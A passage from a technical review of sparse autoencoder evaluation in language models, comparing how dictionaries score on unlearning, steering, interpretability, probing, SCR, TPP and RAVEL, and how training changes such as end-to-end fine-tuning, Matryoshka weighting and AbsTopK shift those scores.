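| | RMU | 28.2% | −3.8 points |
| | ARIA | 0.0% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 32.2% | – |
| | RMU | 25.7% | −2.5 points |
| | ARIA | 0.0% | −1.4 points |

ARIA's 0% scores are not directly comparable with the other figures because ARIA refuses to answer, while a model guessing on these four-option questions would get about 25%. Both models also started at only about 32%, so there was little knowledge to remove. The better evidence for ARIA is that it blocked nearly every hazardous question while barely affecting MMLU.

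The detector relied on answering style as well as subject matter. Li and colleagues traced some of its false alarms to latents for style, including one that fired on openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity training examples.

ARIA does not use the decoder when it runs, and its classifier takes latent values as input, much as a sparse probe does. A ranking of dictionaries by how well they support this kind of unlearning might therefore resemble the sparse probing ranking more than SAEBench's unlearning ranking does. No one has yet used any of these methods to rank many dictionaries, so the opposition between unlearning and RAVEL may be specific to SAEBench's way of clamping latents.

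## Steering compared with interpretability across 90 dictionaries

SAEBench does not include steering, so it cannot show whether dictionaries that do well on its tasks also steer well. The main evidence on steering comes from *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, in which Wang, Hu and colleagues gave each of 90 SAEs a steering score and an automated interpretability score. Interpretability is not a downstream task, but people often choose dictionaries for it, hoping that the latents they can understand will also be useful.

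### The dictionaries and the two scores

Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 30 SAEs on a middle layer of each of three models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. Each set of 30 covers five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), each at six L0 values from about 50 to about 820. None is a Matryoshka SAE, the architecture that stood out most on SAEBench. Every SAE has about 16,000 latents, so differences in width cannot affect the correlation.

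Each SAE's interpretability and steering scores come from the same 100 random latents and the same written descriptions. The interpretability score measures how well a description predicts when the latent fires. The steering score, from 0 to 2, measures how well amplifying the latent brings the described concept into the model's answers. A bad description can therefore lower both scores, which would make them agree more than if each used its own description.

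The descriptions differ from one SAE to the next and also vary in difficulty. One is about gravitational lensing in cosmology, which is hard to work into an answer to an everyday request. Another is "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", which a judge could find in many answers.

Measuring steering is also slow, which may be why so few studies include it. On Gemma 2 2B, it took about 15 hours per SAE, compared with 2 minutes for sparse probing and 18 minutes for RAVEL.

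### How well the scores agree

Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between interpretability and steering is 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs also steers better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The table breaks this down, and its last column gives the range that would contain tau 95% of the time if the two scores were unrelated.

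| Group | SAEs | Tau | Pairs in the same order | Range by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 | 65% | ±0.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 0.22 | 61% | ±0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 30 | 0.46 | 73% | ±0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 0.31 | 65% | ±0.25 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 66% | ±0.34 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | 40% | ±0.34 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 71% | ±0.34 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 68% | ±0.34 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 69% | ±0.34 |
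| L0 near 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 77% | ±0.38 |
| L0 near 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 68% | ±0.38 |
| L0 near 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 59% | ±0.38 |
| L0 near 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 59% | ±0.38 |
| L0 near 520 | 15 | −0.22 | 39% | ±0.38 |
| L0 near 820 | 15 | −0.05 | 48% | ±0.38 |

The paper's table labels the chance ranges for the subgroups as 95% confidence intervals, which makes them easy to misread. The interval for all 90 SAEs, 0.16 to 0.42, describes the uncertainty around the estimate. For the subgroups, Wang, Hu and colleagues shuffled the scores many times and recorded how tau varied, so these ranges are centred on zero. JumpReLU's tau of 0.42 lies outside its labelled interval of −0.33 to 0.33. A real confidence interval would be centred on 0.42 and perhaps about as wide, so roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

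With that much uncertainty, most of the differences between groups could be due to chance. Qwen's tau is 0.24 higher than Gemma 2 2B's, but two groups of 30 could easily differ by that much. The negative tau for Gated SAEs is within the range expected for unrelated scores. The decline with L0 is somewhat more convincing, because it is large and fairly steady across six groups.

The groups also vary in more than one property, although Wang, Hu and colleagues describe them as holding all but one fixed. The 18 JumpReLU SAEs include six L0 values and all three models, and the 15 SAEs at each L0 include five architectures and all three models. In the overall figure, 2,700 of the 4,005 pairs compare SAEs from different models, which nobody choosing a dictionary for a particular model would need to do. The average within a single model is 0.33, or 66% of pairs, so mixing models makes little difference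 to the overall figure.

Sparsity could account for part of the agreement. At equal L0, the average tau is 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36, compared with 0.30 when L0 varies. For sparsity to have this effect, both scores would have to be better at the same L0. Interpretability scores tend to be better at low L0, but it is less clear that steering scores are. Jørgensen and Hansen found that L0 had little effect on steering with Gemma Scope dictionaries. This is compatible with the results of Wang, Hu and colleagues, although Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a contrast. SAEs with a high L0 could steer just as well on average, even if their interpretability scores are worse at predicting which of them steers best.

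The decline may occur because descriptions become less complete as latents fire more often. With 16,384 latents, the average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens at an L0 of 50 and on 5% at an L0 of 820. Each description is based on 15 passages, sampled with more weight on those where the latent fires strongly. These passages may represent a rare latent well but a common one badly. Nobody seems to have tested this.

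### Selecting the latents that steer best

The average steering scores were low, at 0.133 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.171 for Qwen and 0.142 for Gemma 2 9B. Wang, Hu and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect on the model's output masked the relationship between interpretability and steering, so they looked for latents that strongly affect how confident the model is about its next token.

Their test starts from a neutral phrase, "From my experience,", and looks at the probability $p_{\max}$ of the most likely next token. They amplify one latent by a factor of ten and calculate

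$$\Delta C = -\ln p_{\max}^{\text{amplified}} + \ln p_{\max}^{\text{original}}$$

ΔC is −1.39 if amplification raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and +1.39 if amplification lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05. A value near zero means the latent barely changes the model's confidence. The measure does not depend on the latent's concept, so a latent that makes the model certain to write "the" would also pass. The paper is inconsistent about whether the other latents keep their values during the test or are set to zero, and setting them to zero would itself change the model's confidence.

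For each SAE, they tried several selections, from the single most extreme latent to the most extreme 20%, and kept the one that steered best. The average steering scores rose to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289, more than double the originals. Selecting by the output score, an earlier measure from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), gave averages of 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255. The first set of averages is higher by 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper's headline improvement of 52.52% must come from a different calculation, perhaps an average of each SAE's percentage gain. Keeping the best of several selections also raises the scores somewhat by luck, especially when a selection contains only a few latents.

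After selection, tau between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain over its own earlier steering score was −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the latents that steer most effectively, but this tau does not measure how interpretability correlates with the new steering scores themselves.

Suppose three SAEs, from least to most interpretable, have steering scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. If selection multiplies each score by 2.4, the scores become 0.24, 0.36 and 0.48. The most interpretable SAE still steers best, but all three have gained 140%, so interpretability does not predict the gain. If selection instead adds 0.2 to each score, the gains are 200%, 133% and 100%. The more interpretable SAEs now gain less, even though they still steer better. We would therefore expect a tau near zero between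 interpretability and gain if selection raised all the scores by about the same percentage and left the original relationship between interpretability and steering intact.

If the new scores were unrelated to both interpretability and the old scores, the more interpretable SAEs would tend to have smaller percentage gains, because they started higher. A rough calculation, assuming approximately normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, puts tau between interpretability and gain in that case at about −0.21 if the new scores varied as much as the old ones, and about −0.13 if they varied twice as much. The reported interval includes both −0.13 and zero, so the result does not settle whether the new scores are still related to interpretability.

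The two measures also cover different latents. The gain comes from the few selected latents, while the interpretability score is still the average over the original 100. An SAE's best five latents could be very easy to interpret even if most of the others are not, so showing that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering latents would require calculating both scores on those latents.

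The correlation with the new steering scores could also fall simply because selection might bring the SAEs' scores closer together. If the spread of steering scores halves while the underlying relationship stays the same, a Pearson correlation of 0.45 drops to about 0.24. The spread would narrow if every SAE had a few good steering latents and the original differences came mainly from how many useless ones it had. Interpretability could then still predict the share of useful latents in a dictionary, but not how good its best ones are. The paper does not report the spread of the new scores, so it is unclear whether it narrowed.

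### Why a latent that detects a concept may not produce it

The original tau of 0.30 is still modest, and there are good reasons to expect a gap between interpretability and steering. Automated interpretability concerns when a latent fires, while steering depends on what its direction does to the rest of the model. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues measured both abilities for several methods that find a direction for a concept:

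| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.652 | 0.105 |

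The top three methods are nearly tied at detection, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. The probe learns only to classify. The difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. ReFT-r1, the best at steering, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it. Across all eight methods, tau between detection and steering is 0.21, which could easily arise by chance with so few methods. These results compare methods rather than dictionaries, but they show that a method can detect concepts almost perfectly and still steer very poorly.

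A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the concept's strength plus some background noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first number, so the direction that adds the concept is (1, 0). Steering along the detector's direction would also lower the second number unnecessarily.

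SAEs avoid this particular problem by having separate encoder and decoder directions. But the decoder learns to reconstruct the activation, and nothing in its training requires later layers to respond to each direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, work out what the response depends on. Let *v* be a small push to the activation and *J* the matrix that converts such a push into changes in the model's raw scores for each possible next token. Let *p* be the current token probabilities and *r* a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The change in the concept's total probability is then approximately

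$$\Delta P \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where σ is a standard deviation and both it and the correlation weight tokens by their probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the model's output at all. In the four models that Shafran and Geva tested, most of this sensitivity lay in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, out of thousands. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is. It is 0.03 if the concept's tokens have a total probability of 0.001 and 0.3 if they have a total probability of 0.1, so the same push has about ten times the effect in the second case. Alignment, the correlation, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

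Steering has a large effect only when capacity, responsiveness and alignment are all high. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the concept less likely. These factors also vary with context. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the estimated effect of steering towards green was 3.2 times larger at the word "green" than at the end of the prompt. Capacity was more than three times as high at the end, but alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

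These results come from probes and differences in means rather than SAE latents, but the formula applies to any direction. Responsiveness depends on the concept and the prompt, not the dictionary. This is another reason why testing each SAE on its own concepts can distort the comparison.

Arad and colleagues studied the gap in SAE latents directly. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. A latent's input score is the fraction of its top-activating tokens that appear in this list. To compute its output score, they gave the model the phrase "In my experience," and measured how much amplifying the latent raised the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, with a small adjustment for rank.

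They examined 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a latent in layer 22 that had an output score of 0.81 brought hair into a story.

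However, the input score is a narrow measure of detection. A latent that fires on the words leading up to "hair" could detect that context perfectly and still get an input score of zero, since it doesn't fire on "hair" itself. Both scores tended to be low in middle layers. All 90 SAEs of Wang, Hu and colleagues come from middle layers, so the correlation they found might be different in other layers.

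Arad and colleagues report that removing latents with low output scores improves SAE steering on AxBench by a factor of two to three, compared with the scores published by Wu and colleagues. Those published scores were 0.191 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.140 at layer 31. In Arad and colleagues' own replication, SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 before any filtering. The strictest filter raised these to 0.546 and 0.470, so filtering itself multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The filter also drops the concepts whose latents fail it, while the published scores for other methods cover all the concepts.

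A latent can also detect a situation without controlling how the model responds to it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One Gemma Scope latent fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not make the model refuse more often. A nearly ideal detector can therefore be useless for producing the behaviour someone wants. The decoder direction may still be correct, because "this name is unfamiliar" and "I should decline to answer" are different concepts. For the choice between two ways of formatting JSON, however, a single direction worked both as a detector and as a control.

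A latent's description may also fit only what activates the encoder, and not the effect of steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked at latents that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Steering with these latents gave Qwen3 1.7B a contemplative voice and made Gemma 2 2B speak as a collective "we". A judge looking only for AI disclaimers could miss both effects.

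### Evidence that detection does help

Jørgensen and Hansen provide the strongest counterevidence. They used Arad and colleagues' output score to check whether latents influenced the model's output. When they dropped this check and chose latents only by how well their firing matched Stack Exchange tags, steering got only modestly worse. These latents also steered better than random latents when both groups kept their original automatic descriptions, so better labels alone cannot explain the improvement.

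This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents by detection did not improve steering. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on a fixed list, including concepts for which the dictionary may have no good latent, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches between any latent and any common tag. The best detectors may therefore steer well even if detection does not predict steering well among the rest. Jørgensen and Hansen also used wider, sparser SAEs.

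Interpretability and steering success appear only weakly related for randomly chosen latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) compared them for latents from two TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Spearman's rho was 0.060 with ordinary training and 0.144 with an added penalty on large weights. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0007 for the second figure, but this appears to count three prompts per latent as separate observations, and the evidence is much weaker with only 185 latents. Correlations across individual latents tend to be lower than correlations across averages of 100 latents, so these figures do not contradict the tau of 0.30 across whole SAEs.

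### Steering and the other tasks

The study of 90 SAEs compares steering with interpretability, not with probing, RAVEL or unlearning. It also provides little indirect evidence about those tasks. Its tau of 0.298 corresponds to a rho of roughly 0.43 if the scores are normally distributed, and Zhang and Wang found a rho of 0.494 between interpretability and unlearning. If both figures came from the same dictionaries, the correlation between steering and unlearning could be anything from −0.57 to almost 1.

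Work from 2026 has not filled this gap. Jedryszek and Crook ran sparse probing, SCR and TPP on SAEs with several architectures and L0 values, but measured steering only for TopK SAEs at an L0 of 40. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) comes somewhat closer, using 13 Gemma Scope SAEs from one layer to steer a model away from complying with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently predicted how well an SAE balanced safety against usefulness. RAVEL ranks SAEBench's dictionaries almost exactly as reconstruction does, so it probably would not have predicted success at this kind of steering either, although nobody tested it on these 13 SAEs.

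Most of the data needed to compare steering directly with other tasks already exist. Wang, Hu and colleagues also measured sparse probing, SCR and RAVEL on their SAEs and plotted the results against L0, but they did not correlate them with steering. Calculating those correlations would require no new training and no more of the slow steering tests. It would show whether steering agrees with these three tasks on the same dictionaries, but not whether it agrees with unlearning or TPP.

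## One change to training, opposite effects on different tasks

The dictionaries in a panel usually differ in several ways at once, so a correlation between scores on two tasks could come from sparsity, width or architecture. A more direct approach is to change one thing in training and see which scores rise and fall. If SCR improves and RAVEL gets worse while L0 and width stay the same, neither explains the disagreement.

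Two scores that changed only by chance would move in opposite directions about half the time, so opposite movements alone don't show a trade-off. In a real trade-off, the gain on one task and the loss on the other would both be larger than the scores' noise, and the same pattern would appear at several sparsities.

Part of that noise comes from the random seed used in training. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one design was trained five times on activations from Gemma 2 2B, and the standard deviation of its scores was 0.009 on RAVEL and 0.004 on one-latent probing with 113 datasets. If someone trained one dictionary each way and the RAVEL score rose by 0.01, that would be weak evidence that the change in training caused the rise.

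### Fine-tuning on the model's predictions

Ordinary SAE training minimises squared error, which counts errors in all directions equally, although later layers may ignore some directions and depend heavily on others. End-to-end training also looks at the model's output. It runs the model with the original activation and again with the reconstruction, then penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. If *p* is the original probability of a token and *q* its probability with the reconstruction in place,

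$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the original probabilities of two tokens are 0.9 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. It is zero if the probabilities don't change.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the method in 2024 and reported that it explained more of the model's performance "with no cost to interpretability". But it is expensive, because every training step has to run the language model twice and work backwards through it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final stage is enough. The SAE first trains on squared error as usual, then switches to a combined loss for its last 15 to 25 million tokens:

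$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The factor α makes the two terms equal in size. Training recomputes it for every batch but treats it as a constant when updating the weights, because otherwise the KL term would cancel out. The total stays as large as the squared error was, so a ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight. Karvonen also adjusted that penalty by 0.1% at each step to keep L0 steady, which removes the main confounder in the comparisons across panels.

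This stage cut the extra prediction loss caused by the reconstruction by 20–50%. For example, if swapping in the reconstruction had raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.4, a 50% cut would bring it down to 2.2. Much of the improvement seems to come from a simple correction, because an adjustment of rank 2, which can change each of the SAE's weight matrices along only two directions, captured more than half of it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that adapting the language model instead, while leaving the SAE and its dictionary unchanged, cut the extra loss by 30–55% and improved downstream scores.

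### Opposite results for ReLU and TopK

Karvonen fine-tuned dictionaries from the SAEBench suite for 15 million tokens, 3% of their original training, and reran the benchmark. The paper gives the results in graphs and words, without exact values. In ReLU SAEs, probing and RAVEL scores rose substantially, while SCR fell notably. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller, less consistent, and mostly in the opposite direction. SCR and TPP rose, while RAVEL and unlearning fell.

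The number of latents switched off does not explain this difference. These SCR and TPP results came from switching off 20 latents, so Karvonen also tried other numbers and took the best result for each dictionary. The gains for TopK SAEs became larger, especially in wide dictionaries, and ReLU SAEs still got worse on both tasks.

Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they reconstruct badly and their latents' values are too small. This could explain the rise in RAVEL, which penalises poor reconstruction. The explanation is less convincing for probing, because a classifier can compensate for small values. Probing also doesn't use the decoder, so the gain must come from changes in when, or how strongly, latents fire on different texts. Fine-tuning did change the encoder, though it changed the decoder more in most of the dictionaries Karvonen checked.

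The TopK result is harder to reconcile with the idea that RAVEL mainly measures reconstruction. RAVEL and reconstruction rank SAEBench's Gemma dictionaries almost identically, but fine-tuning Karvonen's TopK SAEs improved reconstruction and lowered RAVEL scores. Much of the agreement in SAEBench may therefore come from differences in L0, since a higher L0 improves both scores. RAVEL may also depend more on squared error than on prediction loss, which the fine-tuning targeted.

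These experiments also changed the amount and order of the training data, not only the loss. The fine-tuned dictionaries were trained on 15 million extra tokens, kept in their original order because KL training needs whole passages. Ordinary SAE training shuffles the activations. Karvonen describes no control that continued training on squared error with the same unshuffled tokens, and reports no repeated runs with different seeds.

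### Training end to end from the start

In another experiment, Karvonen trained SAEs in three ways: on squared error for 475 million tokens, on squared error followed by 25 million tokens of fine-tuning, and end to end for all 500 million. The end-to-end SAEs predicted text about as well as the fine-tuned ones, but they scored notably lower on SCR, TPP and RAVEL and had more feature absorption.

Here the tasks agree with one another but not with the reconstruction score. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may find fundamentally different latents that preserve the model's predictions equally well. A dictionary could then be faithful to what the model computes but poor at separating concepts that people have names for, such as gender or profession.

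Another possible cause is the lack of shuffling, which leaves each batch full of closely related tokens. But all the SAEs in this experiment appear to have trained on the same unshuffled text, including those that used only squared error. And when Karvonen fine-tuned SAEBench's TopK dictionaries with 32 passages per batch instead of two, the scores hardly changed. That fine-tuning run was short, though, and related tokens could do more harm over a full end-to-end run.

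Fine-tuning modestly lowered SCR and TPP scores in this experiment, although it had raised them for the TopK dictionaries from SAEBench, which also had a fixed K. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on how the dictionary was trained before fine-tuning, or on chance.

### Balancing a Matryoshka dictionary

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies a distortion in narrow dictionaries. An SAE with too few latents to give every feature its own can lower its squared error by mixing a related feature into an existing latent.

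In one of their examples, a general feature occurs alone 30% of the time and together with a more specific feature 10% of the time. The SAE has only one latent. If the latent's direction matches the general feature exactly, it misses the specific one entirely, and the average squared error is 0.100. The best single direction is tilted about 17 degrees towards the specific feature, which lowers the error to 0.070. Training therefore favours this mixed latent, and a penalty on active latents doesn't prevent this, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one.

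Absorption pulls the other way, since it removes specific cases from a general latent while hedging adds them. The small inner dictionaries that protect Matryoshka SAEs from absorption are also the ones most prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the *m*-th nested dictionary. The largest dictionary has a weight of 1, and each smaller dictionary's weight is that of the next larger one times a fixed multiplier. With five dictionaries and a multiplier of 0.75, the weights are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. A multiplier of 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and 0 gives an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

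They trained ten SAEs with different seeds at each multiplier, all on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 33,000 latents and a K of 40. Probing and TPP scores were highest at a multiplier of around 0.75, better than at either 0 or 1. SCR scores were better at higher multipliers. Using a balanced Matryoshka SAE instead of an ordinary one improves probing and TPP but appears to worsen SCR.

Chanin and colleagues call the SCR result strange because they expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing. The results may differ partly because the two tasks remove different kinds of concepts. SCR removes broad concepts such as gender or sentiment, while TPP removes narrower classes such as dentists or musical instruments. A high multiplier gives more weight to the small inner dictionaries, which tend to hold broad concepts. Running SCR with a narrow unwanted cue would test this explanation.

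### Latents that can be negative

In the usual architectures, a latent's value is never negative, so a dictionary needs separate latents for "male" and "female" even if the model represents them as opposite ends of one direction. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) removes this restriction with an SAE that keeps the K values with the largest absolute value, positive or negative.

They compared it with a TopK SAE that had the same K and training data, at two layers of each of four models. Each cell gives the TopK score followed by the AbsTopK score:

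| Model and layer | Probing | SCR | TPP | RAVEL | Unlearning, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 14 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.27 | 0.36 → 0.42 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M, 3 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Pythia-70M, 4 | 0.61 → 0.57 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
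| GPT-2 small, 6 | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.57 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, 8 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.15 → 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.48 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B, 18 | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.26 → 0.35 | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3 4B, 20 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.36 → 0.45 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| **AbsTopK higher** | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

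AbsTopK wins 35 of the 40 comparisons and loses five. Its gains are most consistent on SCR, where each is at least 0.04. Chanin found that, with ten latents, a difference had to be about 0.03 to be reliable. Some of AbsTopK's advantage on SCR may arise because the test switches off a fixed number of latents. Switching off 20 latents that each cover both ends of a direction can remove as much as switching off 40 ordinary ones.

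The unlearning scores may be reversed. Zhu and colleagues write that they subtracted the original score from 1 so that higher would mean more forgetting, but a higher SAEBench score already means more forgetting. On SAEBench's scale, 0.93 would mean that Gemma 2 2B answered only 7% of the biology questions correctly, far fewer than it would by guessing. At the same layer, none of the dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained scored above 0.31. If the subtraction reversed the scale, the 0.93 is an unremarkable 0.07, and AbsTopK lost on unlearning in seven of eight cases. Its overall record would then be 29 wins and 11 losses, with SCR and TPP consistently better and unlearning usually worse.

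The unlearning scores for the two smallest models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, are doubtful because the test needs questions that the model can reliably answer. Both models did so badly on MMLU that Zhu and colleagues left them out of another experiment.

In that other experiment, Zhu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B towards safer responses to harmful requests, at two layers in each model. AbsTopK beat TopK at all four layers, by 0.4 to 3.1 points on safety and by 0.7 to 2.5 points on MMLU. Steering therefore improved along with SCR and TPP, although the experiment tested only one kind of behaviour.

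These comparisons all use one K per model, about a tenth of the length of its activation vectors. For Gemma 2 2B, K is 230, which is higher than usual. Zhu and colleagues do not report results from repeated training runs.

### Choosing different training activations

Ghosh and colleagues changed only which activations an SAE trained on. One version used a random sample. The other used farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen, and so favours unusual ones. For Gemma 2 2B, their tables allow 24 comparisons at a budget of 50 million tokens, covering four architectures, two widths and several sparsities:

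| Task | Farthest-point higher | Tie | Farthest-point lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| SCR | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| TPP | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| RAVEL | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Unlearning | 14 | 2 | 8 |

SCR scores fell every time, by 0.056 on average, and also fell in all 24 comparisons at 5 million tokens. Unlearning scores rose more often than they fell, but the changes were uneven. One JumpReLU dictionary's score rose from 0.084 to 0.221, while one ReLU dictionary's fell from 0.206 to 0.128.

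The sampling method also changed L0. BatchTopK SAEs with a target L0 of 80 ended up at about 80 after random sampling but only 58 to 60 after farthest-point sampling. This difference could explain the unlearning and TPP results, because unlearning often does better at lower L0 and TPP usually does worse. It probably doesn't explain the drop in SCR, because SCR was higher at an L0 of 80 than at 160 in most of the full-data dictionaries.

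### Which changes are real trade-offs

The table shows the usual direction of each change. A dash means the study either did not run the task or reported no clear effect.

| Change | Probing | SCR | TPP | RAVEL | Unlearning | Tasks up–down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a ReLU SAE | Up | Down | Down | Up | – | 2–2 |
| Fine-tuning a TopK SAE | – | Up | Up | Down | Down | 2–2 |
| End-to-end training from the start | – | Down | Down | Down | – | 0–3 |
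| Matryoshka multiplier from 1 to 0.75 | Up | Down | Up | – | – | 2–1 |
| AbsTopK instead of TopK | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up, or down if reversed | 5–0 or 4–1 |
| Farthest-point instead of random sampling | Down | Down | Down | Down | Up | 1–4 |

SCR and TPP move together in five of the six cases, which fits their similar design. TPP and unlearning move in opposite directions in two of the three cases that include both, or in all three if the AbsTopK column is reversed. The strong negative correlation between TPP and unlearning across Ghosh and colleagues' 12 dictionaries may therefore not be due only to those dictionaries' architectures.

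None of the changes fully passes the test for a trade-off. Fine-tuning ReLU SAEs comes closest, because Karvonen held L0 roughly constant and describes the opposite changes as large. The dictionaries also come from a suite with several sparsities, although Karvonen does not count how many of them show the pattern. The result for TopK SAEs fails the test because the changes were small and the gains on SCR and TPP became losses in the other experiment.

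The results for balanced Matryoshka SAEs are the best protected against noise, with ten seeds per setting, but they cover only one sparsity and one width. Farthest-point sampling was tested at many sparsities, but its gain on unlearning is uneven and L0 also changes. End-to-end training from the start shows no trade-off between these tasks, because every reported change is a loss. AbsTopK shows a trade-off only if its unlearning scores are reversed.

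Settling the ReLU case would take fairly little compute. It would require several fine-tuning runs per dictionary at each sparsity, and a control group trained on squared error for the same 15 million tokens. The trade-off would be real if probing and RAVEL scores still rose and SCR scores still fell relative to the control, and if these changes were larger than the differences between runs.

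## How much of the disagreement is noise

Most of the studies discussed so far trained each dictionary once and scored it once, so some of the disagreement between tasks could be random. A score can change when someone reruns the test on the same SAE or retrains the SAE with a different random seed. Chanin's audit of SAEBench measured both effects and how closely the benchmark's scores agree with one another, but it did not cover steering or unlearning.

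### Agreement among four dictionaries

Chanin trained two panels of four designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all with about 33,000 latents. The mixed panel consists of a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE with a K of 50, and the same two types with a K of 100. The Matryoshka panel consists of four Matryoshka SAEs with a K of 100 that differ only in whether one, two, three or four random widths are drawn at each training step. The nested dictionary of each width drawn has to reconstruct the activation.

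The average Spearman's rho between scores was 0.44 in the mixed panel and 0.08 in the Matryoshka panel. Chanin left out any score that varied less between SAEs than between checkpoints of the same training run, which left 30 scores in the mixed panel and 17 in the Matryoshka panel.

Many of these scores are versions of the same test. SCR and TPP each come in seven versions that switch off different numbers of latents, and several scores measure reconstruction in slightly different ways. The audit has 34 scores, which make 561 pairs. If the six basic measures, such as squared error, count as one test, 80 of those pairs compare two versions of the same test. If these 80 agreed perfectly and all the others were unrelated, the average rho would be 0.14, so repeated versions cannot explain all of the 0.44.

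The 0.44 is also hard to interpret because the SAEs in the mixed panel differ only in architecture and K, so most of the tests might favour the same architecture or the same K.

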